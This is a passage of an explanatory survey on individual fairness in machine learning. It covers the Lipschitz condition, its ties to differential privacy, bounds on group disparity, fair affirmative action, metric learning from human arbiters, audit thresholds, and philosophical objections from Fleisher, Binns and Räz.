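The Lipschitz condition can block the use of proxies without anyone having to identify them. For two otherwise identical loan applicants with 60 and 40 of the hundred shopping habits described earlier, the group-blind model predicted repayment rates of about 90 and 80 per cent, because the habits revealed their race. If the metric ignores shopping, the applicants are at distance 0 and must have the same chance of a loan. This requirement applies however many weak clues the model combined, whether or not its designer knew about them, and however large the vendor's loss.

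The protection depends on the metric. If the regulator based the distances on predicted repayment, using the same records, the two applicants would be 0.1 apart and their shopping habits could affect their chances. A metric that treats the postcode as a relevant difference would allow redlining. Under the condition, a public document sets out which features may count, so people can dispute a choice that would otherwise be left implicit in the model's training.

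Another entry in the "Catalog of Evils" is reverse tokenism, which means rejecting a token member of the majority, rather than accepting a token member of a minority as in ordinary tokenism. If a Black applicant who was refused a loan accuses a bank of discrimination, the bank can point to an obviously better qualified white applicant whom it also refused. By refusing that one good customer, it could answer every such accusation.

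The condition makes it hard for the bank to refuse a strong white applicant as a token. If that applicant is within 0.05 of other strong applicants who are certain to get loans, the applicant must have at least a 95 per cent chance too. To refuse the applicant for certain, the bank would have to cut the chances of everyone within that distance to 5 per cent or less. The condition also stops the bank from deliberately choosing weak members of a minority ahead of stronger ones, provided that the stronger ones are close to people it accepts.

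A randomised rule produces some rejections of this kind by accident. Among 100 applicants with a 95 per cent chance of approval, about five will be refused, and the bank could point to one of them. But if the trusted data owner makes the draw, the bank cannot choose who is refused. In any case, the applicants' chances are a better test of whether the bank discriminates, since little can be inferred about them from a single refusal.

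### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy has the same mathematical form as individual fairness. A curator who holds a database answers questions about it with some random error. To express this as a Lipschitz condition, replace individuals with databases and outcomes with answers, use the relative distance D_∞, and set

d(x, y) = ε × (the number of people who are in one database but not the other).

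With ε = 0.1, adding one person to the database can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. Individual fairness is more general than differential privacy because it allows any metric. The loss function also has a counterpart in differential privacy, where an analyst wants an answer close to the true one, much as a vendor wants an accurate picture of each customer.

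Privacy researchers have since adopted the general form of the condition. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews work since 2013 on a version of privacy that depends on distance. For example, a phone might report a random location instead of its true one, chosen so that the report makes nearby true locations hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. This requirement is the Lipschitz condition with D_∞. One common method solves the vendor's linear program with true locations in place of people and reported locations in place of outcomes.

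Goldberg and colleagues point out that individual fairness concerns how a rule treats different candidates in the same pool, whereas stability conditions such as differential privacy concern how the rule's results change when the data change. A selection could be fair to every pair of applicants this year and still shift sharply if one reviewer changed one score.

A fair classification may still reveal sensitive information to an advertiser. Dwork and colleagues imagine a network that achieves statistical parity for people who are HIV-positive. An advertiser could still target those who have AIDS if the network achieved parity by leaving out people who have HIV without AIDS. They left open whether the Lipschitz condition, given a suitable metric, would hide such facts better.

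They also borrowed a method from differential privacy, the exponential mechanism, to avoid solving the full linear program. It gives each person x a randomly chosen stand-in y, who is usually someone similar, and then treats x as it would treat y. The probability of choosing y is

e^(−d(x, y)/2) / Zₓ,

where Zₓ is the number that makes x's probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a population consists of x, someone at distance 1 from x and someone at distance 4. The weights are 1, 0.61 and 0.14, so x keeps their own place with probability 0.57 and gets the others' with probabilities 0.35 and 0.08. The formula in *Fairness Through Awareness* lacks the ½ in the exponent, but Xie and colleagues include it. It is needed because Zₓ also varies from person to person, and without it the ratio between two people's chances can approach e^(2d) instead of e^d.

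The loss in this setting is the average distance between people and their stand-ins, and it depends on the metric's doubling dimension. This is the smallest k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball. On a line, two half-length intervals cover an interval, so k = 1. In a plane, it takes seven discs of half the radius to cover a disc, so k is about 2.8. The number of people within distance r of someone can grow like r^k, while the weight on each of them shrinks exponentially with r. When k is large, the many moderately similar people can therefore together outweigh the few who are very similar.

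Dwork and colleagues prove that if the doubling dimension k is bounded and no two people are too close together, the average loss stays below a constant regardless of the number of people. They expect many metrics in machine learning to have bounded doubling dimension, although the space of databases in differential privacy does not. The constant grows at least exponentially with k. They also prove that for some metrics, every rule that satisfies the condition with D_∞ has an average loss at least proportional to k, so no algorithm could eliminate the loss for those metrics. They leave open whether the upper bound has to grow exponentially.

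## What individual fairness implies for blind rules and for group rates

The Lipschitz condition does not refer to race, sex or any other protected attribute. Whether an individually fair rule may use such an attribute and how much results can differ between groups both depend on the similarity metric. The test-score example below is invented, and its results follow from the definition of individual fairness.

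### One set of test scores, two metrics

A college uses a test to decide whom to admit. Its applicants belong to two groups, S and T, and the distribution of scores in S is the same as in T but shifted down 10 points. Scores run from 0 to 90 in S and from 10 to 100 in T, with applicants at every score. The college knows only each applicant's score and group.

Suppose the regulator ignores the group and defines the distance between two applicants as the difference between their raw scores divided by 100. An S applicant and a T applicant who both scored 60 are then at distance 0, so they must have the same chance of admission. The same holds at every other score, so under this metric individual fairness requires the college's rule to be group-blind.

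A blind rule can still be unfair, however. A sharp cut-off at 50 points is unfair for the same reason as the bank's fixed cut-off, because the chance of admission jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off when it may change by at most 0.01 per point. A rule that gives each applicant a percentage chance equal to their score, such as 60 per cent for 60 points, would be fair.

Now suppose the regulator decides that the 10 points reflect worse schools rather than less ability, and adds 10 points to every S score before comparing applicants. Under this corrected-score metric, an S applicant with 60 points is at distance 0 from a T applicant with 70, so the two must have the same chance. A blind rule doesn't use group membership, so it can treat these two alike only by giving everyone with 60 points the same chance as everyone with 70. By the same reasoning, applicants with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100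 points must all have the same chance. If the chance never falls as scores rise, everyone in between must have that chance too, so the rule gives every applicant the same chance.

A blind rule could avoid this only by letting the chance rise and fall every ten points. Even under that absurd rule, applicants' chances could differ by at most 0.05, because the chance can change by only 0.01 per point and must return to its starting value after ten points.

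A rule that uses the group can add the 10 points to S applicants' scores. An S applicant with 60 points and a T applicant with 70 would then both have a 70 per cent chance. This is fair under the corrected-score metric but unfair under the raw-score metric, because a T applicant with 60 points would have only a 60 per cent chance. Individual fairness can therefore require blindness or rule out every sensible blind rule, depending on the metric.

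More generally, let x stand for a person's other features and a for their group. If

d((x, a), (x, a′)) = 0

for all x, a and a′, every individually fair rule must ignore the group. If this distance is above zero, the rule may treat the two people differently. It may even have to, if the metric also puts people with different features from different groups at distance 0.

The example assumes that the college has no other information. If applicants' postcodes revealed their group exactly, a rule could use the postcode to add the 10 points. That rule would satisfy the corrected-score metric and still be formally group-blind, because it would not take group as an input.

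### Methods that leave the group out of the metric

Much of the later work on individual fairness uses metrics that ignore the protected attribute. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) review methods that combine the two kinds of fairness. They state that similarity "is defined using non-sensitive features". They also describe a version of individual fairness that requires the prediction to stay nearly the same when only the sensitive attribute in someone's record is flipped.

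*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) starts from a similar definition, in which an algorithm is individually fair if it gives the same output for records that differ only in the protected attribute. The paper treats this as the best way to approximate fairness through unawareness when the system is opaque. Used this way, individual fairness tests for blindness, the approach it was meant to replace. The paper also warns that a system can pass for two protected attributes separately and fail for the pair. This can happen, for example, when the test allows a margin of error. If changing someone's race can shift their chance by 0.05, and changing their sex can do the same, changing both could shift it by 0.10, exceeding the margin.

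Convenience probably explains some of these choices. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) measure similarity by the straight-line distance between people's non-sensitive features. They say they chose this measure for simplicity, and that a faithful metric would require deep knowledge of the particular use.

The choice also affects what an audit can find. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) describes a test called "fairness through awareness", which matches Black prisoners with the white prisoners most like them in other respects and compares the predictions. All four models treated the Black prisoners significantly worse. The matched prisoners were not identical, so their remaining differences may explain part of this result. The matching also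 assumes that a feature means the same in both groups. If arrests are a weaker sign of danger in Black men, as argued in Nyarko and colleagues' survey, the test pairs Black men with white men who pose a greater risk, and therefore understates the unfairness.

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned the same idea into a training method. They based it on the experiment in which researchers replace names common among white applicants with names common among Black applicants and see whether the résumés do worse. The designer specifies "sensitive directions", which are differences between two records that should not count. The distance between two people is the length of the difference between their records after these directions are removed.

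Training then alternates between two steps. For each person in the data, the algorithm looks for a similar record on which the model makes a worse prediction, with a penalty that grows with distance from the original. It then adjusts the model to predict better on the records it found. If names are a sensitive direction, changing a name adds little or no penalty. If the model marks down Black names, the algorithm will therefore keep finding altered résumés on which the model does badly, until the names make little difference. The method also trains the model to be accurate, because it compares each prediction with the correct answer for the original person. A designer can learn the sensitive directions from data and include proxies among them, so the method can do more than deleting a column.

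Fleisher objects that requiring a model's results to stay the same when only an applicant's race changes loses the benefit of awareness. A college with an affirmative action policy might regard a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. The method would count this policy as unfair, because a model that meets the requirement cannot take race into account in this way. Fleisher leaves open whether the method's other advantages outweigh this drawback.

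The objection holds for the directions designers usually choose, but the mathematics allows others. In the test-score example, a designer could declare that moving from T to S while losing 10 points makes no difference. A model insensitive to this combined change would treat an S applicant with 60 points like a T applicant with 70. It would need the group as an input, and someone would have to decide that 10 points was the right correction.

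### The largest possible gap between groups

The metric also limits how unequal the groups' results can be. *Fairness Through Awareness* measures this with the Earthmover distance. Imagine each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible applicants. The Earthmover distance is the least average distance over which someone would have to move S's pile to give it the shape of T's. If h(x, y) is the share of the earth that moves from x to y, then

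d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y),

where the minimum is over all ways of turning one pile into the other.

Let bias(S, T) be the largest gap in average chances of an outcome that any individually fair rule could produce between the groups, using total variation to compare people's chances. Dwork and colleagues prove that if d satisfies the triangle inequality and no distance is greater than 1, then

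bias(S, T) = d_EM(S, T).

One half of the proof pairs each member of S with a member of T. The chances of the two people in a pair can differ by at most the distance between them, so the groups' average chances can differ by at most the average distance within pairs. This holds for every pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance.

The other half shows that some fair rule reaches this limit. Finding the most unequal fair rule and finding the way to move the earth with the least work are dual linear programs, so their best values are equal. The solution to the first gives every person a number, and the numbers for any two people differ by no more than the distance between them. If no distance exceeds 1, shifting all the numbers so that the smallest is 0 puts them between 0 and 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

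In the example, each S applicant can be paired with a T applicant who scored 10 points more. Under the raw-score metric, the two applicants in each pair are 0.10 apart. No other pairing has a smaller average distance, because the groups' average scores differ by 10 points. An individually fair rule can therefore produce a gap of at most 10 percentage points in admission rates. Admitting each applicant with probability equal to their score divided by 100 produces exactly that gap. Under the corrected-score metric, the two applicants in each pair are at distance 0, so every individually fair rule gives the groups equal admission rates.

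A blind cut-off puts no such limit on the gap in admission rates. With a cut-off of 50 points, the gap equals the share of S applicants who scored from 40 to 49, since their counterparts in T all get in. If 80 per cent of S scored in that range, the gap would be 80 percentage points. Individual fairness can therefore protect S much better than blindness alone, even under the raw-score metric.

The limit is a worst case, so a particular rule may produce a smaller gap. It also applies when the relative distance replaces total variation, but it may then be higher than any fair rule can reach. A linear program still gives the exact largest gap, but Dwork and colleagues left open whether anything as simple as the Earthmover distance describes it.

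### Why equal rates are not enough

If the regulator wants equal admission rates, it could require statistical parity directly, without a metric. Parity has one strong advantage, which is that when both groups receive each outcome at the same rate, nobody can learn anything about a person's group from their outcome, however many proxies went into the decision. Dwork and colleagues still reject parity as a sufficient definition of fairness. They give two reasons besides the example of the talented students.

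The first is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the college admits the best-scoring half of T and a random half of S. The admission rates are equal, but the S students will probably do worse, and the college can later cite their results as a reason to admit fewer of them. *Machine learning fairness notions* calls this weakness of parity "laziness" because careless selection is enough to cause it. Dwork and colleagues mention a variant in hiring, where a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but takes less care to invite the strongest ones.

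The college's policy violates individual fairness under either metric. An S applicant with 90 points has a 50 per cent chance of admission, while a T applicant with 90 or 100 points is certain to get in. The S applicant is at distance 0 from the T applicant with 90 points under the raw-score metric, and from the T applicant with 100 points under the corrected-score metric.

Xu and Strohmer (2024) reply in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* that the problem largely disappears if the decision-maker seeks the most accurate rule that satisfies parity, because such a rule selects carefully in every group. This is a good answer for a college that wants able students from both groups, but it does not help against a vendor who wants S to look bad. *Fairness Through Awareness* assumes that nobody can trust the vendor.

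The other reason is subset targeting, which works because parity between two groups does not guarantee parity between parts of them. Suppose an advertising network shows an advertisement to 100 people in each group, choosing members of S who are likely to want the product and members of T who almost certainly don't. If 60 of the S members and 2 of the T members click on it, the advertiser can use a click as a sign of membership in S, even though both groups saw the advertisement equally often. Individual fairness would prevent this if its metric placed keen customers close together whatever their group, because keen members of T would then have to see the advertisement about as often as those in S. Xu and Strohmer do not claim that seeking accuracy solves this problem.

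### Fair affirmative action

Parity and individual fairness can also conflict. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with two very different groups, here given round numbers. A bank has 1,000 customers, 100 in group S and 900 in group T. Under the metric, which reflects creditworthiness, the customers form two clusters that are far apart, and people within each cluster are almost identical.

| Cluster | Members of S | Members of T | Loan offer |
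|---|---|---|---|
| Lower credit | 90 | 90 | Standard |
| Higher credit | 10 | 810 | Better |

The bank treats similar people similarly, so these offers are individually fair, but only 10 per cent of S sees the better offer, compared with 90 per cent of T. A hostile bank could replace the standard offer with an insulting message that drives customers away. It would lose 90 per cent of S but only 10 per cent of T, and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

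Adding parity as a further requirement removes the gap but makes the bank's information useless. Let p be the chance of seeing the better offer in the lower cluster and q the chance in the higher one. Parity requires

0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q,

which holds only if p = q. Everyone must have the same chance of the better offer, regardless of their credit.

Dwork and colleagues therefore propose keeping parity and dropping the Lipschitz condition for pairs of people from different groups. This fits the idea of preferential treatment, and it also makes sense if information about distances between groups is less reliable than information about distances within them. Their method, which they call "fair affirmative action", has two steps.

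The first step gives each member of S a set of stand-ins in T, with a probability for each. The stand-ins must be as close as possible on average, and together they must cover T evenly. Similar members of S must also have similar probabilities of each stand-in. The second step solves the linear program for T alone, with a loss function that also counts the vendor's losses on the members of S whom each person in T represents. If μₓ(y) is the probability that y stands in for x, and p_y is y's chance of a good outcome, then x's chance is

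pₓ = Σ_y μₓ(y) · p_y.

The procedure preserves parity because the stand-ins for S, taken together, are a representative sample of T. It also preserves the Lipschitz condition within each group. Since it uses close stand-ins, it tends to match strong members of S with strong members of T, which protects against the self-fulfilling prophecy. A regulator could also leave S out of the loss function, so that the vendor would have no influence over how the procedure treats S. This might be appropriate when the vendor knows little about S or has a history of discriminating against it.

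It gives up the guarantee between groups, so someone in T may have a lower chance than an equally creditworthy person in S. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on how large these violations can be on average. A violation is the amount by which the treatment of
someone in S differs from that of someone in T beyond what the metric allows. The average of the largest violation for each member of S is no greater than the average distance between members of S and their stand-ins.

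For an S applicant with 60 points, the obvious stand-in is a T applicant with 70. The procedure does not allow this exact matching, because S applicants one point apart would then have entirely different stand-ins, and the metric lets their stand-in probabilities differ by only 0.01. Each applicant's stand-ins must cover a wide range of scores, which brings the chances of strong and weak S applicants closer together. This restriction seems stricter than the example requires. Exact matching would also achieve parity, and it would satisfy the Lipschitz condition within S because the rule already treats T applicants with 70 and 71 points similarly.

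Dwork and colleagues also suggest adjusting the metric so that it stays as close as possible to the original while making the Earthmover distance between the groups small. They argue that the original metric may miss potential that people have had no chance to develop, so one of the strongest members of S should count as similar to one of the strongest members of T. The corrected-score metric is a simple example. They do not solve the problem of overlapping groups, such as women and members of an ethnic minority.

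### Meeting in the middle

The two-step procedure fits S to the distribution of T. *Matching Code and Law* (Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann, 2017) instead moves every group towards an intermediate distribution, the barycentre, which minimises the average squared change in people's scores. If S and T are the same size, S applicants gain 5 points and T applicants lose 5. If S is a tenth of the applicants, S applicants gain 9 points and T applicants lose 1.

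A parameter θ sets how far the correction goes, from 0 (raw scores) to 1 (parity). With groups of equal size, θ = 0.5 moves each group's scores by 2.5 points and leaves a gap of 5. A bank could choose a value just large enough to pass the 80 per cent rule. Applicants keep the same order within their group at any value of θ. One drawback is that the method lowers the scores of whichever group is ahead, so a usually disadvantaged group would lose points if it happened to score higher.

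Zehlike and colleagues accept that any such correction breaks individual fairness between groups. If groups have different scores, a rule that never ranks a lower raw score above a higher one can achieve both individual fairness and parity only by giving everybody the same score. In the college example, the raw-score metric requires a blind rule. If the chance of admission also never falls as scores rise, each T applicant has at least as good a chance as the S applicant 10 points below. The groups' average chances can then be equal only if both applicants in every such pair have the same chance, which means everyone has the same chance.

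Xu and Strohmer prove a more general result. They start with predictions that differ between groups and look for the smallest change, measured by squared error, that achieves parity. Under mild assumptions, this change always violates the Lipschitz condition, and so does any optimal step part of the way towards parity. Relaxing the condition to allow differences of up to K times the distance does not remove the violation, however large K is. The correction gives different results to two people from different groups who started with the same prediction. The distance between them is 0, so even the relaxed condition requires that they get the same result.

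A looser form of individual fairness allows some group correction, because it requires only that people less than ε apart end up less than δ apart. If ε is 5 points and δ is 10, the full correction for two equal groups just fails, since it separates applicants with the same raw score by 10 points. Half the correction separates them by 5, so applicants whose raw scores were less than 5 points apart end up less than 10 apart, which is allowed.

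These results depend on measuring distance without regard to group. Xu and Strohmer point out that the optimal correction treats similar people similarly if similarity means the same position within one's own group. In the example, an S applicant with 60 points and a T applicant with 70 have the same position, so this "relative similarity" is the corrected-score metric.

### Whether individual and group fairness conflict in principle

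Binns (2020) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two kinds of fairness express the same moral concerns. Individual fairness seems to rest on consistency, the principle of treating like cases alike, and group fairness on egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control. But to apply consistency, someone has to decide which differences between cases count, and egalitarian reasons can inform that decision.

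Binns gives the example of a college that believes adversity costs applicants from one group an average of 100 points on the SAT. The college could express this belief through statistical parity, or through a metric that treats a score of 1500 in that group as similar to 1600 in the other. If it believed instead that the gap came from personal choices, it could use a metric based on raw scores, or a group measure such as equal calibration, which allows different admission rates if they reflect real differences in later success. On this view, raw scores and parity conflict because they reflect different beliefs about the cause of the gap, and each belief can be expressed as either an individual or a group measure.

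The test-score example largely supports this. Once the regulator adopts the corrected-score metric, every individually fair rule satisfies parity, so the two do not conflict. However, admitting a random half of S satisfies parity but violates individual fairness, so a college that chose parity to express its belief would still need some protection against careless selection.

Equal calibration can require correcting scores, even though Binns pairs it with raw scores. If the test itself is biased, so that S applicants with 60 points graduate as often as T applicants with 70, equal calibration requires the 10-point correction. If worse schooling also lowers S students' chances of graduating, so that a score of 60 predicts the same result in both groups, calibration supports using raw scores although the cause is unjust. A college that attributes the gap to disadvantage therefore still has to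 say whether the disadvantage distorts the test or also affects what students can later achieve.

A further difficulty arises if the regulator's belief lies between the two extremes. If it thinks that disadvantage accounts for 4 of the 10 points, it will add 4 points to S scores. The Earthmover distance is then 0.06, and individually fair rules can produce a gap of up to 6 percentage points. If the regulator also requires exact parity, any rule that never favours a lower corrected score must again treat everyone the same. Binns could reply that exact parity is the wrong group measure for someone with this belief, and that a limited gap would express it better. That seems right, but the two measures then agree only after someone has quantified the disadvantage.

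Binns acknowledges that such assumptions are hard to establish and politically contested. The correction is also an average, so an S applicant who went to an excellent school gets the same 10 points as every other S applicant. Whichever kind of measure the college uses, people who disagree about the cause of the gap will still disagree about whether an S applicant with 60 points should have a better chance than a T applicant with 65.

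## Where the similarity metric comes from, and objections to it

Under individual fairness, whoever sets the distances has to settle that disagreement. Dwork and colleagues conceded that justifying access to a suitable metric is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected any metric in use to be society's best current approximation of the truth, and they suggested several sources for one.

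The simplest way to get a similarity metric is to use an existing score. Lenders already compare people by credit score, and colleges by grades and test results. Dwork and colleagues also pointed to a medical system that finds similar heart patients. Fleisher objects that such a system is unlikely to include the moral judgements that a fair comparison needs. The same objection applies to credit scores, which are designed to predict repayment.

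Dwork and colleagues also suggested using machine learning to set distances within each group, and human insight to compare people across groups. A designer could build a metric for the majority and then assign each minority member the position of the majority member they most resemble. The corrected-score metric in the test-score example works this way. A panel of experts could provide the human insight by stating the distance between any two people. Experts' time is expensive, so Dwork and colleagues asked how few questions the panel would need to answer to approximate the whole metric.

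### Asking a human arbiter

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes learning the metric from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise similar people without having to explain why. The arbiter judges whether one person is more like a second or a third, and sometimes gives the distance between two people as a number from 0 to 1. Ilvento expects people to find the comparisons much easier, so the method uses few numerical questions.

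The algorithm starts with one person, r, chosen as a representative. It uses the arbiter's comparisons to sort everyone else by distance from r, which takes roughly 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 people. The arbiter then states the distances from r to the nearest and farthest people on the list. If these differ by more than a chosen margin α, the algorithm splits the list in half and does the same for each half. Once the distances at the two ends of a segment differ by at most α, everyone in the segment gets the distance of the member nearest to r.

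The distance between any two people x and y is then estimated from their distances to r:

d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, the difference between x's and y's distances from r, used as an estimate of the distance between x and y, can never exceed the true distance. If x is 0.3 from r and y is 0.5 from r, then x and y are between 0.2 and 0.8 apart. Rounding can push an estimate above the true distance by at most α, so subtracting α from every estimate prevents overestimates.

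Underestimates are safe because the Lipschitz condition only limits how differently a rule may treat two people, so a rule that respects distances that are too small also respects the true ones. But the decision-maker then has to treat people more alike than fairness requires. If every estimate were zero, everyone would have to get the same chances. A single representative r can cause this problem, since two people who are both 0.3 from r get an estimated distance of 0 even if they are 0.6 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several representatives and takes the largest estimate for each pair.

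Choosing the representatives at random works if many people have plenty of close neighbours. In Ilvento's illustration, people are points in a square with sides of length 1, and 31 per cent of them have at least 4 per cent of the population within a distance of 0.1. About 155 random representatives would then ensure, with 95 per cent probability, that no distance estimate involving one of those people is more than 0.6 too low. This guarantee is weak, because two random points in the square are only about 0.5 apart on average. Ilvento calls the guarantees conservative and wanted mainly to show that the approach could work. The method would also be laborious, since sorting 1,000 people for each of 155 representatives would take about 1.5 million comparisons, three times the number of pairs.

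To cover new applicants, the method has to learn to predict from a person's features whether that person is within a given distance of a representative. Ilvento assumes that this is possible, and suggests that if it isn't, the decision may always need human oversight.

The main results also assume that the arbiter is consistent and that different arbiters agree. A relaxed version allows arbiters to call a comparison "too close to call" and to give slightly inaccurate numbers, which makes the final estimates less accurate. If arbiters disagree a little, the designer can use the smaller distance, but Ilvento recommends discussing large disagreements, since society may have no shared view of who is similar. Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy and public policy.

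### Learning a metric from comparisons alone

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, do without numerical questions and allow for mistakes. For example, they would ask a doctor whether one chest X-ray is more like a second or a third in its evidence of pneumonia. They assume that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. The probability that someone judges i to be closer to j than to k is

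1 / (1 + e^(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²)).

If the squared distances are 1 and 3, the person will choose j 88 per cent of the time. If the distances are equal, the person will choose j half the time.

The metric must also have a particular form,

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)),

where x and y are two people's lists of features and the matrix K sets how much each difference, or combination of differences, counts. The algorithm makes a first estimate of K and then adjusts it in small steps to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true K as the numbers of people and steps grow.

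They tested the algorithm on invented data and on real records about employment, credit card default and diabetes. They trained classifiers to be fair under the learned metric, then measured their fairness under both the learned and the true metric. The results differed by between 0.14 and 0.60 per cent. However, the "true" metric was random, and a computer generated the answers from it. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a metric of the assumed form, but people's judgements of similarity may not have that form. The researchers also used half of all possible comparisons, which is about 840,000 answers for the 120 people in the invented data. At five seconds each, these would take a person about 1,170 hours.

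### How the choice of threshold changes an audit

An auditor who has a metric must still decide how close two people have to be to count as similar. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each person's prediction with the average for everyone within a chosen distance, giving closer neighbours more weight. A large difference identifies an individual whom the model may have treated inconsistently, whereas the Lipschitz condition identifies only pairs. The measure is also more lenient than the Lipschitz condition. For example, someone with a predicted chance of 50 per cent whose two equally close neighbours have chances of 0 and 100 per cent matches the average, despite differing from each neighbour by 50 points.

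Zhao and Ng also trained models to keep these differences small. On American census data, their best model predicted high incomes with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for high and low earners) of 0.737. About 18 per cent of people had predictions more than 0.005 away from their neighbours' average. An earlier method, SenSeI, scored 0.710 at a similar rate of inconsistency. A standard penalty on differences between pairs did almost as well, scoring 0.735, so the new method's main benefit seems to be that it identifies individuals.

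The result depends on how large the neighbourhoods are. When Zhao and Ng widened the radius from the closest 5 per cent of pairs to the closest 25 per cent, the average inconsistency in one version of their method rose from 0.15 to 0.22. If the radius is too small, some people have no neighbours and get a perfect score because there is nobody to compare them with. This happened to a quarter of the people in one small medical dataset.

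Ding, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, found that the threshold for the largest acceptable difference between predictions can change which method looks fairest. Some audits calculate this threshold from distances inside each model, so every model has its own standard. On hospital records, the thresholds for four training methods ranged from 0.275 to 0.416. A difference of 0.45 between two predictions exceeds the lowest threshold by 0.175 but the highest by only about 0.03, so a model can look fairer just because its internal distances are larger. When the researchers applied one fixed threshold to seven methods on a second set of hospital records, the method that had ranked last came first. They compared predictions for different tasks, such as death and length of stay, rather than the treatment of two people facing the same decision, but the same problem could affect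 any audit that takes its threshold from the model under examination.

Some work borrows the language of individual fairness without comparing people. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave a language model pairs of similar medical exam questions and told it to treat similar cases alike. Accuracy on 1,273 questions rose from 68 to 84 per cent. The metric compares the wording of the questions, and consistency helps because similar questions often have the same answer. Some of the improvement may have come from asking the model to reconsider when its answers conflicted. The experiment did not test whether the model treats patients fairly.

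### Similar treatment that is still unfair

A rule can satisfy the Lipschitz condition under a perfect metric and still be unfair. Fleisher's college that rejects everyone is one example. In another, a tool scores defendants' risk of reoffending in an individually fair way, and its makers then raise every score by the same large amount. The differences between defendants stay the same, so the tool still satisfies the condition, but every defendant can complain that it overstates their risk.

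One reply is that these cases are wrong for reasons other than unfairness. Fleisher answers that if a rejected applicant called the treatment unfair, nobody would want to correct them. A better reply is that Dwork and colleagues combine the condition with the decision-maker's own interests, and a college that wants students has no reason to reject everyone. However, that reply doesn't address the untrusted vendor in their framework.

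*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) shows how such a vendor could target a group while still meeting the condition, which is preserved by any change that never moves any two scores further apart. If many members of a group score just above the cut-off for a job, lowering everyone's score slightly will exclude mostly them. The cut-off itself violates individual fairness, but an audit of the scores alone would find no violation.

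Räz also describes a "folding" attack. Suppose the vendor replaces every score x between 50 and 60 with 100 − x, and subtracts 20 from every score above 60. Scores of 51, 59 and 80 become 49, 41 and 60. No two applicants' scores are further apart than before, so the scores remain individually fair. But if most members of a group scored between 50 and 60, the weaker of them now rank above the stronger, which sets up the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues had used as an objection to statistical parity.

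The vendor also loses everyone above 60 points, so the attack makes sense only if the vendor cares little about losing them. Räz notes that group fairness measures would detect some of these manipulations.

### Whose judgements the metric contains

Asking arbiters for the distances can build their prejudices into the metric. Averaging many people's answers cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones, as Fleisher points out. If every arbiter places a man and a woman with identical records 0.1 too far apart, averaging a thousand answers still gives a distance that is 0.1 too large.

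Fleisher knew of no work on learning metrics that explicitly considered implicit bias, but Ilvento suggests a way to check for bias. The arbiter says whether a sensitive feature, such as gender, should affect a comparison. If not, other arbiters judge the same people with that feature removed or changed, and a different result suggests bias. The check uses blindness to test a judgement rather than to make a decision, and it is imperfect because other details may reveal the person's gender. Fleisher recommends also checking group statistics, which can reveal bias that is visible only across many cases.

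Unbiased arbiters would still have to decide which differences matter. Fleisher compares two colleges that train algorithms on their past admissions. At the first, the algorithm learns to favour white applicants. Its predictions of success are accurate, because racism at the college and in the job market holds Black students back. The second college adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and for less access to preparation. For each college, someone could construct a metric under which its decisions are individually fair. To distinguish the two, we must already have judged that the first use of race is unfair and that the second is fair, or at least less unfair. Fleisher concludes that treating similar people similarly cannot be the definition of fairness, because nobody can apply it without already knowing much about what is fair.

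People may also disagree about what they are trying to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) use "construct" to mean a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as someone's risk of reoffending. They call fairness an essentially contested construct because people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Similarity for the purpose of a decision seems to be contested in the same way. If two arbiters disagree about a distance because they mean different things by "similar", averaging their answers will not measure either meaning more accurately.

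The best reply is that the metric does depend on moral judgements, but is meant to expose them to public debate. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be "open to discussion and continual refinement" (quoted in Räz). Fleisher agrees that a metric could help collect such judgements and find decisions that conflict with them. The objection therefore counts against individual fairness as a definition of fairness, but much less against its use as a test. Publishing a metric does not guarantee agreement, though Ilvento hopes that people will agree more easily about specific cases than about general principles.

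### Values without a common scale

Fleisher also argues that an accurate metric is impossible for some decisions. Suppose an admissions committee that values both community and intellectual achievement is choosing between Bridget and Claire. Both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The committee cannot decide. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, which clearly improves her application, but the committee still cannot decide. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should have settled the matter. Philosophers call values like these incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure.

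Fleisher turns this into a contradiction by adding Alice, an ideal applicant. Because the committee cannot choose between Bridget and Claire, the two must be equally far from Alice both before and after the retake. But the retake also brings Claire closer to Alice, so no set of distances can satisfy all these requirements.

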